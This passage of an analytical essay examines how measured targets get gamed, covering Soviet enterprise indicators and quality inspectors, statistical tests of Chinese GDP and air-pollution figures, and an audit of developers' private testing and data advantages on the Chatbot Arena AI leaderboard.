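If managers did whatever the plan counted, planners could try counting something better. Gregory and Harrison report that the first reform experiment of this kind dates from 1932, although historians used to think that serious proposals began only after Stalin's death. It closely resembled the later experiments and, like them, ended quickly.

The best-known attempt came in 1965 under the premier, Alexei Kosygin. Baydakov and Mau describe its main measures in *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy*. Planners cut the number of centrally set indicators by a factor of about 3.5, replaced gross output with sales as the main target, and gave profitability more weight. The reform was also meant to give workers and managers a greater financial interest in their plant's results.

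Unlike an output target, a sales target doesn't count goods that sit in a warehouse. But this helps only if customers can refuse to buy, and most Soviet customers took what they could get. The sales total also included the cost of materials, so the clothing factory in the earlier example would still have gained just as much from using expensive cloth.

Profit was an improvement in that respect because it falls when costs rise, but a factory can also raise it by using cheaper materials. If a coat sells at a fixed price of 100 roubles and costs 90 to make, a lining that is 5 roubles cheaper raises the profit from 10 roubles to 15. Soviet shops could do little about it, and the planner would see only that the factory had become more profitable.

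The economy grew by 3.5 to 5.5 per cent a year in the five-year plan that followed, and Baydakov and Mau credit the reform with speeding up growth. They attribute the reform's reversal to a political system whose leadership would not accept the deeper changes that market incentives required. But the growth figures are weak evidence for the effect of the new indicators, because the same reform also abolished Khrushchev's regional economic councils and brought back the industrial ministries, which could have affected output regardless of the indicators.

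Looking at individual plants didn't settle the matter either. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet text on the new measures, points out that a rise in plants' profits means little unless we know how fast those profits were growing before, and that those data were missing. Profits could also rise more slowly than the capital used to earn them. If a plant's profit grows by 10 per cent while its capital grows by 15 per cent, each rouble of capital earns about 4 per cent less than before.

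In the 1970s planners offered enterprises larger bonuses for proposing counterplans, annual targets above those in the five-year plan. The scheme resembled the one Weitzman modelled and had the same weakness if the higher figure became the normal target. A plant that could make ten more units than planned might offer two more each year for five years and seem enthusiastic each year. The number of enterprises that offered counterplans is therefore poor evidence of success, because some of the extra output would have come from capacity that managers hid when the original plan was drawn up.

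A 1979 decree introduced another indicator, normative net output, to remove the reward for expensive materials. Planners gave each product a standard value for the wages and profit that went into it and ignored the rest. In the clothing example, a coat would count for 20 roubles whether the cloth cost 40 or 80. Because the value was standard and not based on actual wages, a factory also couldn't raise its score by employing more people than it needed.

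But somebody had to set a standard for every product, and much of the information came from the producers. Suppose two coats each take 20 roubles' worth of work, but the standard is 18 roubles for one and 24 for the other. The factory has a reason to make the second coat, whichever one customers want. Nazarenko (2021), who examined foreign analysts' writing on the 1979 measures and the experiments of the early 1980s, gives both positive and negative assessments of the reform.

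The American economist Gertrude Schroeder had already called this succession of changes a "treadmill of reforms" in 1979. Hewett (1984) agreed but thought the point incomplete, because Western specialists were on the treadmill too, working as hard as the Soviet leaders and making as little progress. By then Soviet leaders were introducing new reforms every five or six years, roughly in time for the next five-year plan. Managers could reasonably expect any new indicator to be temporary, so they had little reason to reorganize a plant around it.

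### The promise at Shchekino

The chemical plant at Shchekino, south of Moscow, became the best-known test of a promise not to change targets. In 1967 the authorities agreed to keep the plant's wage bill fixed for several years, even if the plant cut staff. Managers could use part of the savings to raise the pay of those who stayed.

This might work because the remaining workers share in the savings. If a plant with 1,000 workers, each earning 100 roubles a month, cuts 100 jobs and keeps half of the savings, it has 5,000 roubles a month to share out, or about 5.50 for each remaining worker. Under the usual rules, planners would have cut the wage bill once they saw that 900 workers were enough. The remaining workers would then have been doing more work for the same pay, so managers had good reason to keep the extra 100 workers.

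Shchekino's managers responded much as the theory of the ratchet predicts. By the mid-1970s the plant had cut about 1,500 jobs and more than doubled its output. Chemical output depends heavily on equipment, so the promise can't explain all of that growth. The job cuts are better evidence, because they show that the plant had employed many people it didn't need.

The Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed the method in 1969, and other enterprises adopted it. But during the 1970s the planners went back to adjusting Shchekino's targets and wage bill, and took away savings that the plant had expected to keep. Other plants often got weaker guarantees to begin with. A ministry that was short of money or output looked for plants with something to spare, and Shchekino's savings had shown that it was one of them.

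No manager could enforce the promise, because the people who made it could also change it. The drinks company in Chile had a similar problem with its sales goals, but its salespeople could leave for another employer. One broken promise at a famous plant probably also made managers elsewhere more cautious, though the effect would be hard to measure.

### Inspectors who could refuse weapons

The armed forces had an advantage over most Soviet customers because their own representatives worked inside the factories and could refuse the output. Harrison and Simonov's *Voenpriemka* (2000), named after the Russian term for military acceptance, traces the system to a statute of February 1930. Four years earlier, the army had planned to attach 16 to 18 officers to defence plants, but only to gather information and give advice. The new military representatives could watch production, read factory records,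 test finished weapons and reject them. They answered only to the defence ministry.

By 1940 there were 20,281 of them, about two-thirds working for the ground forces. Harrison and Simonov guess that a typical plant had a team of 30 to 50. Every factory also had a technical control department, which was supposed to reject bad products and report violations to the ministry. But the ministry had an output plan to meet, so officials at every level might help conceal defects.

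The defence ministry wanted plenty of weapons but, unlike other ministries, had little to gain from accepting bad ones. Other ministries could measure their success in tonnes of steel or metres of cloth, whereas nobody measured national security by the number of tanks alone, and soldiers would be the first to suffer if the tanks didn't work.

Industry resisted, mostly over prices. Contracts often started with a provisional price, and the final price covered whatever the factory had spent. Factories withheld their cost records from the military representatives, sometimes claiming the figures were secret. In one case from 1935, the defence ministry paid 123,900 roubles a tonne for a chemical that cost no more than 70,000 to make.

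This way of setting prices also weakened the inspectors' power to refuse goods. Suppose a factory makes 100 shells at a cost of 10 roubles each and the inspectors reject 20. If the final price covers actual costs plus the usual 3 per cent, the army pays nearly 12.90 roubles for each good shell instead of 10.30, and the factory loses nothing. It could even sell the rejects elsewhere, sometimes to the army itself for training. The finance minister, Grigorii Grinko, complained in 1937 that factories therefore had no reason to make fewer defective goods. The government's Defence Committee passed two resolutions on the subject that September.

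Historians disagree about how strict the representatives were. David Holloway thought some may have formed a "family group" with the factory director and used their influence to get supplies. Arthur Alexander described them manipulating the accounts so that a plant that was late one month still earned its bonus. Mikhail Agursky and Hannes Adomeit rejected the idea of such collusion. The tank factory in Chelyabinsk that reported its August 1943 output two weeks early almost certainly had military representatives on site, which fits Alexander's description, but one wartime factory is too little evidence to resolve the disagreement.

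Harrison and Simonov rely largely on the army's own papers, which are full of complaints about industry. These papers are good evidence of the conflict but don't show how much it improved the weapons. Even so, military representatives were still inspecting defence plants in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government tried something similar in civilian industry.

### Gospriemka

The civilian version was called *gospriemka*, "state acceptance". After trials at some enterprises in 1986, the government introduced it in January 1987 at about 1,500 more. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), a paper based mainly on the Soviet press, describes the programme's first seven months. The 1,500 were only 3 per cent of industrial enterprises but included many of the largest, so the inspectors covered a fifth of industrial production and 60 per cent of civilian machine-building.

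The inspectors were independent of the enterprises, and at first they used their power to reject goods. Industrial output in January and February was lower than a year earlier, partly because of bad weather and transport problems. By the end of February, rejected goods awaiting repair amounted to 10 to 20 per cent of what the plants had made. At a plant in Kazakhstan, none of the truck scales passed inspection, and in March the employees refused to work because they thought the inspectors were being unfair.

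Rejections cost workers their bonuses. One brigade leader wrote to the minister that average earnings had fallen by 30 per cent, and Gorbachev acknowledged losses of 20 to 30 per cent at some plants. Yet a party journal estimated that workers were to blame for only a fifth of quality problems. It attributed the rest to how managers organized production and quality control, which means that workers were largely penalized for problems they couldn't fix.

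Some things improved. Workers began to consult technical standards that had gone unused for years, and factories built or borrowed measuring instruments they should already have had. One machine-tool plant based bonuses on whether goods passed at the first, second or third attempt. In some plants, inspectors also helped find the causes of faults, which was probably more useful than repeatedly sending back the same product.

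Other plants found ways around the inspectors:

- One waited until dark to present its goods, when defects were harder to see.
- In Latvia, bicycles and mopeds that had failed went back to the workshop for repair, but the plant shipped them straight to shops and counted them in its quarterly output.
- The director of a machine-building plant took old acceptance stamps and attached them to rejected goods.
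- At four or more factories, managers called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, and delivered what they made that night.

Managers could face prosecution for repeatedly releasing bad goods, but no law dealt with evading an inspection.

Officials reported 20 per cent fewer rejections in the second quarter of 1987 than in the first. Either better products or weaker inspection could explain the drop, and the CIA found signs of both. In March, a worn-down inspector passed a batch of industrial scales the fourth time it was presented in one day, although it was still defective. A television factory persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they would record. An instrument plant near Moscow obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents, which made its goods acceptable without improving them.

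The reasons for giving way were understandable. Many factories couldn't make good products because they had outdated equipment or got bad parts from suppliers that *gospriemka* didn't cover. They still had to meet their output targets. The plan for 1987 called for 2 per cent more tractor capacity and 4 per cent more television sets than in 1986, but in the first half of the year production fell by 5.5 and 10 per cent respectively. Gorbachev's plan to modernize industry also depended on machines that the inspectors were holding back.

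In mid-1987 the government still planned to add another 727 enterprises to the programme in January 1988. The programme faded before the end of the decade, though its decline is much less well documented than its beginning. Its results were evidently limited, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reported in 1989 that almost a quarter of new machines supposed to meet world standards did not.

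### Independence, refusal and bad news

The military and civilian inspectors had similar formal powers. They differed mainly in who supported them when a factory missed its target.

| Checker | Answered to | What it could refuse | Could its superiors afford bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory's control department | Factory and its ministry | Finished goods | Seldom, as the ministry needed the output |
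| Party control commission | Party leadership | Nothing directly, but could recommend penalties | Seldom, as managers were scarce |
| Military representatives | Defence ministry | Weapons | More often, as the army had to use them |
| *Gospriemka* inspectors | State standards committee | Civilian goods | For a few months |

Officials' independence depended more on their job than on who they were. Gregory and Harrison describe how Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the fight against disloyal managers as head of party control, then became their ardent defender when Stalin made him minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich changed similarly when he moved from overseeing transport for the party to running the transport ministry, and he was soon demanding more rails and investment.

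Inspectors needed to be independent of regional officials as well as the factory. *Gospriemka* inspectors didn't work for the factory director, but in April 1987 senior officials in Lithuania bypassed them and got the standards committee to allow "deviations" in bicycles and motorcycles. The military representatives had less to fear from regional officials because they reported to the customer.

The power to refuse had little effect when checkers couldn't see the goods. Harrison and Simonov mention bank officials who had to approve payments for construction work but had only enough staff to audit the paperwork. These officials were helpless when the builder and the client agreed to hide a problem. *Gospriemka* inspectors did see the goods, at least during working hours, but many parts came from factories where they had no authority. Some also began checking deliveries, as military representatives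 did, but this could have diverted the worst parts to customers outside the programme instead of eliminating them.

The planner's willingness to accept bad news is the hardest of the three conditions to establish, because it can change within weeks. In spring 1987 several senior officials suggested that growth mattered less than quality, and lower output targets would have given the inspectors more freedom. But in June Gorbachev told the Central Committee that nobody was releasing the country from its five-year plan. So factories had to both improve quality and raise output, with largely the same equipment. An operator of an AI leaderboard would face a smaller version of this choice if checking scores properly meant removing the most popular models.

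Soviet reformers concluded instead that customers should do the checking. In March 1987, an economic journalist said at a public lecture that the buyer was the best inspector, and the audience applauded. Even Georgii Kolmogorov, who ran the standards committee, accepted that the market should eventually regulate quality in most cases. But he thought state inspectors would still be needed wherever a monopoly left customers without a choice, as it did in much of Soviet industry in 1987.

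## Statistical tests of official figures in China

Most of the Soviet evidence comes from what emigrants told interviewers or insiders told the party. Economists who study China have looked for gaming in the official figures themselves, using two kinds of test.

One way to test official figures is to look for bunching, an unusual number of results just on the right side of a target. Suppose officials get credit for each day with a pollution index of 100 or less. If a city reports 40 days between 96 and 100 but only 10 between 101 and 105, somebody has probably lowered some of the figures to meet the target. The other way is to compare the reported figure with one that the reporter doesn't control, such as a satellite reading. A bunching test needs only the reported data, but it misses pollution that is understated by the same amount every day. A comparison can catch this, provided both figures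 measure the same thing.

China began to move away from central planning in 1978, and by the years these tests cover, firms sold most goods on markets. But the central government still appointed regional leaders and promoted them partly for meeting numerical targets, so they had much the same reasons to cheat as the party leaders of Ryazan.

The worst Chinese case dates from the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to raise output quickly. In a comment printed with *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the economist Wei Xiong describes how regional leaders overstated grain harvests. Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes and the state takes 30 per cent of the reported harvest. If leaders report 150 tonnes, the state takes 45, which leaves people 55 tonnes to eat instead of 70. Xiong cites research that found excessive procurement made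 the famine of 1959–61 more severe. The central government sent no relief for the first two years and went on exporting grain. Xiong doesn't expect a repeat, because the government now has many other sources of information, some of which economists also use to test official figures.

### Provincial output and tax receipts

China's provinces calculate their own gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what they produce. Their statistical bureaus are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and decide whom to promote. The national bureau calculates a separate national total, and from the mid-2000s the provinces' figures added up to about 5 per cent more than that total.

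The gap was larger for investment, because local governments reported it project by project, without audits or penalties for errors. By 2016 the investment reported by the provinces exceeded the national figure by about 13 per cent of GDP. The provinces balanced their accounts by recording large net inflows of goods from elsewhere, for which they had no data.

The national bureau clearly knew about the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues used value-added tax to check whether it had corrected enough. Until 2016, three-quarters of this tax went to the central government, so a province that invented 100 yuan of tax revenue would have owed the central government 75. If the rules and their enforcement stay the same, tax revenue from industry should grow as fast as industrial output. Between 2009 and 2016, the tax revenue grew about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the official output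 figures.

Industry made up roughly a third of the economy, so this correction alone lowers GDP growth for 2010–16 by 1.1 percentage points a year. A similar correction for wholesale and retail trade brings the total to 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues also adjusted construction, based on their lower estimate of investment, which brings the total to 1.8. With all three corrections, growth before adjusting for inflation was about 9.7 per cent a year instead of the official 11.5.

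They also tried a different method, estimating how provincial industrial output before 2008 had moved with electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade, tax revenue and the brightness of night lights, then using these indicators to predict later output. In a comment published with the paper, David Dollar pointed out that the two methods disagree about the years just after the financial crisis. The model in this comparison leaves out the tax and light data.

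| Period | Overstatement of yearly growth, tax method (points) | Overstatement of yearly growth, statistical model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| 2012–16 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2010–16 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Dollar suspected the tax method was at fault. The government had restored tax exemptions for some exports in 2008, so exports could recover for several years without bringing in more tax. Dollar concluded that an overstatement of about one point in recent years was robust. That seems the safest reading, although Chen and colleagues regard the model's estimates as a lower limit, because provinces were already exaggerating somewhat before 2008.

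Liaoning and Inner Mongolia later published new GDP figures that allow a partial check of the tax method. The figures, released after corruption cases against the provinces' leaders, were about 22 and 11 per cent below those of the year before. The tax method had put the provinces' overstatement in 2015 at 9 and 15 per cent. It was right that both had overstated GDP, but its estimates of the amounts were well off. The new figures may not be accurate either. Xiong notes that new leaders could get larger subsidies by exaggerating how much their predecessors had overstated GDP, and that these provinces also admitted to inflating tax revenue, which was supposed to be too costly to fake.

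Some commentators think fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong understate their output rather than exaggerate it. Understating reduces what they owe the central government and, as with Nove's wise director, leaves them some unreported output to add in a bad year.

### Blue-sky days

From 2000, large Chinese cities had to publish a daily air pollution index, and a day that scored 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) describes how these days counted towards the yearly grading of 113 cities. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automated monitoring equipment got the full 20 points for air quality if at least 85 per cent of its days were blue-sky days, and none if fewer than 30 per cent were. Between those two levels, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. A city could therefore earn credit by lowering a day's index from 101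 to 100, but not by lowering it from 140 to 105.

Bunching below 100 doesn't prove that anyone falsified data, because cities sometimes cleaned their air by temporarily closing factories or banning cars to reach their targets. But random variation in the weather prevents a city from controlling pollution precisely enough to stop just short of 100. Honest efforts should therefore produce a smooth hump below 100, and a sudden drop exactly at 100 suggests that somebody changed the numbers.

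*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) had already found a break at 100 in the published index for 37 cities. Ghanem and Zhang objected that the index itself can create a break, because the formula that converts pollution into index points changes at certain levels. For sulphur dioxide, one index point covers a range of concentrations three times as wide just above 100 as just below it, so even unmanipulated data would show a jump there. Ghanem and Zhang obtained the confidential measurements behind the index and tested those instead.

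Ghanem and Zhang tested reports of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, from 111 cities and found a statistically significant drop at the cut-off in 61 of them. Chance alone would produce five or six. The version published in 2014 puts the share at about half. Ghanem and Zhang found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted. The suspicious PM10 reports were more common on days with little wind and good visibility, when residents would have been least likely to doubt them.

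Cities may have been able to lower their reported pollution through selective disclosure, without inventing readings. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 data per day, so officials could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. If the concentration is 80 for half the day and 160 for the other half, the true average is 120, but a city that keeps only the cleaner half reports 80.

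A break at the cut-off doesn't show how many days officials altered. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that 4 to 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were manipulated. A smooth distribution doesn't rule out manipulation either, since officials who lowered every reading by the same amount would leave no break.

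### The switch to automatic reporting

Between 2012 and 2014 the central government took over most of the reporting from cities. Until then, city environmental bureaus had collected air pollution readings and sent them on without any outside check. Stations then began sending hourly data to the central government and the public in real time, and software flagged stations whose readings were inconsistent with those nearby. The minimum number of hours of readings needed for a daily PM10 average rose from 12 to 20.

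*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used the switch to measure how much pollution cities had been hiding. Cities joined in waves, and those that already had PM10 data had deadlines of 1 January 2013 or 1 January 2014. The study covers 654 stations in 123 of these cities. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, and there was no reason for true pollution to jump on the day a city changed its reporting system, so a sudden jump in the readings would have to come from the reporting.

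Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre immediately after the switch. Greenstone and colleagues call this a 35 per cent increase because they compare it with the average after the switch, 99.5 micrograms. Compared with the average of 85 micrograms that stations reported in 2012, the increase is about 41 per cent.

Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did temperature, rain, humidity or wind. Satellites measure particles in the whole column of air above a place, so they are only a rough guide to what people breathe, but they should have detected a real increase of this size. Cities could also have picked a convenient season for the change, but readings jumped by even more, 57 micrograms, in those that waited for their deadline and so had less choice about the date.

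The jump varied widely from city to city. It averaged 28 micrograms in the first wave and 65 in the second. Readings at one station in Zhuzhou had stayed close to 11, then became several times higher and began to change with the weather and the seasons. Readings at a station in Beijing barely changed. Of the 74 cities with enough data to test separately, 33 had a clear increase, and in 12 the estimated increase was above 75 micrograms.

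The largest jumps were in poorer and more polluted cities. An index of corruption convictions among city officials did not predict the jumps, which suggests that pressure to meet the target mattered more than general dishonesty. Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, but their test measures the strength of the evidence that a city lowered readings near the cut-off, while the jump when monitoring was automated includes underreporting at every level. Perhaps richer cities mostly lowered readings on borderline days and poorer ones lowered all their readings.

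To see whether the increase lasted, Greenstone and colleagues compared cities that switched at the start of 2013 with cities that switched a year later. They matched each station with its nearest neighbour in the other group and found that reported PM10 was roughly 24 to 32 per cent higher in the cities that had switched throughout the first year. They call the increase "immediate and lasting" in the 2022 journal version, but the evidence for the last six months is weaker, and in some versions of the calculation the difference in that period could be due to chance. The bunching did disappear after the switch, with no break in PM10 readings at the official limits.

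The old figures had also misled the public. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the switch, though publicity about smog also increased and probably caused part of the rise.

### Capturing the people who run the monitors

Automatic reporting made it harder to change a reading after it was taken, but officials could still interfere with the air around the instrument. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, mention cities that sprayed water near the sensors and officials in Xi'an who stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Each firm ran stations in cities scattered across several provinces, to make it less likely to grow close to any one local government.

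The cities could still hire these firms for other work, such as running additional local monitors. Fisman and colleagues looked at city-firm pairs that did business with each other at some point between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city gave a firm a contract in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points more if the firm ran that city's official stations than if it didn't. Before the reform, the average chance was 12.5 per cent. The increase came mainly from cities whose party leader was still young enough to be promoted.

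After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3 to 5 per cent, while satellite readings stayed the same. Local authorities also shifted their penalties away from polluters within 15 kilometres of a station and towards those farther away. Cities chose whether to sign, so this was not a controlled experiment, but reported pollution and satellite readings had moved together until the contracts began.

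Soviet military representatives may have become compromised in a similar way. The distortion in China was much smaller than the one that automation had exposed, but Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the improvement in real air quality from bringing in outside firms in the more polluted cities that signed such contracts.

### Clean water where the meter is

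Even an accurate meter can distort what officials do, because it measures only one place. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) studied the stations that monitor the country's main rivers. A station detects pollution from factories upstream but not from those just downstream. From 2003 the central government used the readings in deciding which local officials to promote.

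Suppose a monitoring station has one factory upstream and one downstream, each discharging 10 tonnes of waste, and officials can cut the total by 6 tonnes. If they split the cut evenly, the station records a fall of 30 per cent, which matches the true reduction. If they make the whole cut upstream, the station records a fall of 60 per cent, although the total has still fallen by only 30 per cent.

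Officials did regulate upstream factories more strictly. According to *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), factories immediately upstream emitted 57 per cent less than those immediately downstream. They were also 24 per cent less productive, mainly because they had to invest more in pollution-control equipment. The productivity gap appeared only after the targets came in, so earlier differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain it. The stricter regulation extended only a few kilometres upstream.

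This is output distortion without false reporting. The water at the station really was cleaner, so an audit of the readings would have found nothing wrong. A held-out test has the same limitation as such an audit, since developers can still concentrate on the kinds of question they expect the test to contain.

Officials can also time their efforts to improve measured results. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) shows an internal city government order from December 2017 that temporarily closed a list of polluting firms. How long they stayed closed depended on the readings at three monitoring stations.

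## Audits and insider accounts of AI leaderboards

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models. Economists could compare China's pollution figures with satellite readings that no city controlled, but this audit had no such outside measure, so it examined how the operator ran the site: which developers tested unreleased models there, how often each model appeared, and which results became public. The data cover about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers.

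### How votes become scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site calls each such comparison a battle. The share of battles a model wins would be a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. The operator therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

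1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, and the operator converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of their battles, and a model 17 points ahead about 52 per cent. Each score has a margin of error. A model's official rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better after allowing for these margins, so models with similar scores can share a rank.

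The method can rank models that were never compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it ranks A above C. But this works only if each model's results are a fair sample of its performance, visitors keep asking similar kinds of questions, and a chain of battles connects all the models. Singh and colleagues argue that the operator's policies violated the first condition and put the other two at risk.

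### Private tests before a launch

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues used an automated browser to collect 5,864 battles, asking the models in each one to identify themselves. Many of the models were unreleased and appeared under code names. Meta had 27 of these on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release that April, Google had ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Singh and colleagues found no unreleased models from academic laboratories.

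A model's answers about who owns it are not fully reliable. Some of the 27 attributions depend on only one or two answers, and several of the Arena team's test models gave answers identifying them as ChatGPT. Fourteen other models gave no answer naming an owner. Still, a few wrong attributions would not change the picture much, and LMArena did not dispute the figure for Meta in its published reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

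Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. They doubt that a company could retake the lead so quickly without testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but Google might instead have had its next model almost ready.

The two sides disagree more sharply about whether private testing was a privilege. Singh and colleagues describe an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many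 as for OpenAI or xAI.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on it. Singh and colleagues disclosed Cohere's submissions and explained how the audit began. In late 2024 they noticed that one of Cohere's models was getting few battles. They asked the operator why, and during those discussions learned that some companies were privately testing several variants. They say Cohere had never done so before, and that it later entered private variants to measure the benefit.

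LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in future that every developer may test several variants. This suggests that its earlier rules did not make that clear, and if few developers knew, the option would mainly have helped those who did. But the promise doesn't show that LMArena refused any developer who asked.

### The best of many variants

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and their scores differ only because different visitors happened to vote on them. If scores follow a normal distribution, each has an 84 per cent chance of being less than one standard deviation above the mean. The chance that all ten scores are below that level is about 18 per cent, so the best score exceeds it more than four times in five. On average, the best score is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, as in the earlier example of ten runs. This average rises more slowly as variants are added,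 reaching about 2.0 with 27 variants and 2.25 with 50.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, on LMArena's live leaderboard without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins overlapped and that the gap was therefore statistical noise.

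LMArena is right about the noise. If these are the usual 95 per cent margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the scores of two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. If it tested ten identical copies, the best score would be about 17 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Because the versions differed, at least part of the gap could reflect a real difference in how much visitors liked their answers.

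The paper's simulation is less helpful. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. By the calculation above, the first result would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among variants, and the second about 27. These figures support LMArena's complaint that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the result depended on it.

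LMArena itself estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises a score by about 11 points. Luck alone would produce a gain of roughly that size, so the estimate probably leaves out real differences between variants. LMArena added that the advantage shrinks as new visitors vote. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would cut the error to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 more to about one. New votes do reduce the effect of luck, but a company gets much of its publicity in the first days after a launch, before most of those votes come in. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. It has changed other rules since.

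Real differences between variants remain as votes accumulate. Suppose the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The top scorer of ten would then average about 34 points above the mean variant, and about 27 of those points would remain with more votes. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

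Whether choosing a model variant by its Arena score is a benefit depends on how well visitors' votes reflect what other users need. A developer that picks the highest scorer of 27 variants gets the one that Arena visitors like best, which may not be the best at writing software or summarizing contracts. LMArena's first public reply was that it ranks only the model a developer releases, so that developers can't just report their highest score. This answer disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, because a model developer can see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

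### Who gets the visitors' questions

Each battle also gives developers a sample of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google's 19.2 per cent. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent.

LMArena said that the true share for open models was 40.9 per cent, and accused Singh and colleagues of counting only the fully open-source ones. But the paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6 per cent, so the two sides nearly agree on the total and differ mainly over which models to call open. LMArena's figure also doesn't affect the comparison between companies, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8 per cent of the data.

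The operator influences these shares by choosing how often to show each model. On their busiest days in the audit's sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34 per cent of battles, while the start-up Reka's model never appeared in more than about 3 per cent. These peaks are rough because the sample had only 100 to 200 battles a day. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is reasonable for a website, but it also gives the leading developers more material to help them stay ahead.

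Private variants add to the imbalance because each one brings in additional questions. Developers that run their own models can record every question those models receive. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask the leaderboard's operator for a 20 per cent sample of the model's battles.

The questions are useful partly because visitors repeat them. In a set of questions that Cohere received, 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of that data in the final stage of training. They then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering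 many academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came from the first 30 per cent. The extra training helped the model with Arena-style questions but did not improve its MMLU score.

But MMLU is only one other test, and its multiple-choice questions are very different from conversation. The model might have become better at answering people's everyday questions, which MMLU barely measures, or worse at long tasks that neither test includes. Singh and colleagues trained each version only once, so the small changes in the MMLU score may be due to chance.

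LMArena objected that the experiment is not evidence about scores on the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6 per cent with the Arena ranking. But that correlation comes from models in general, and it could be weaker for a model trained on data this close to the test, the situation Goodhart's law describes. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data can raise a model's score on Arena-style questions. It doesn't show how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard, or that any developer trained its models this way.

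### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, with no announcement, although the operator's public code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80 per cent of proprietary models, 88 per cent of open-weight models and 89 per cent of open-source ones. An operator has to retire old models to make room for new ones, and the gap between the groups is modest. The lack of notice is harder to defend, and LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

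Removing a model can affect the scores of others because the mix of visitors' questions changes over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of non-English questions rose from 24 to 44 per cent. A model removed early was judged mostly on English, so if it was strongest in Russian, its old score is too low for today's mix of questions. Models that lost to it in the early battles then look weaker than they should.

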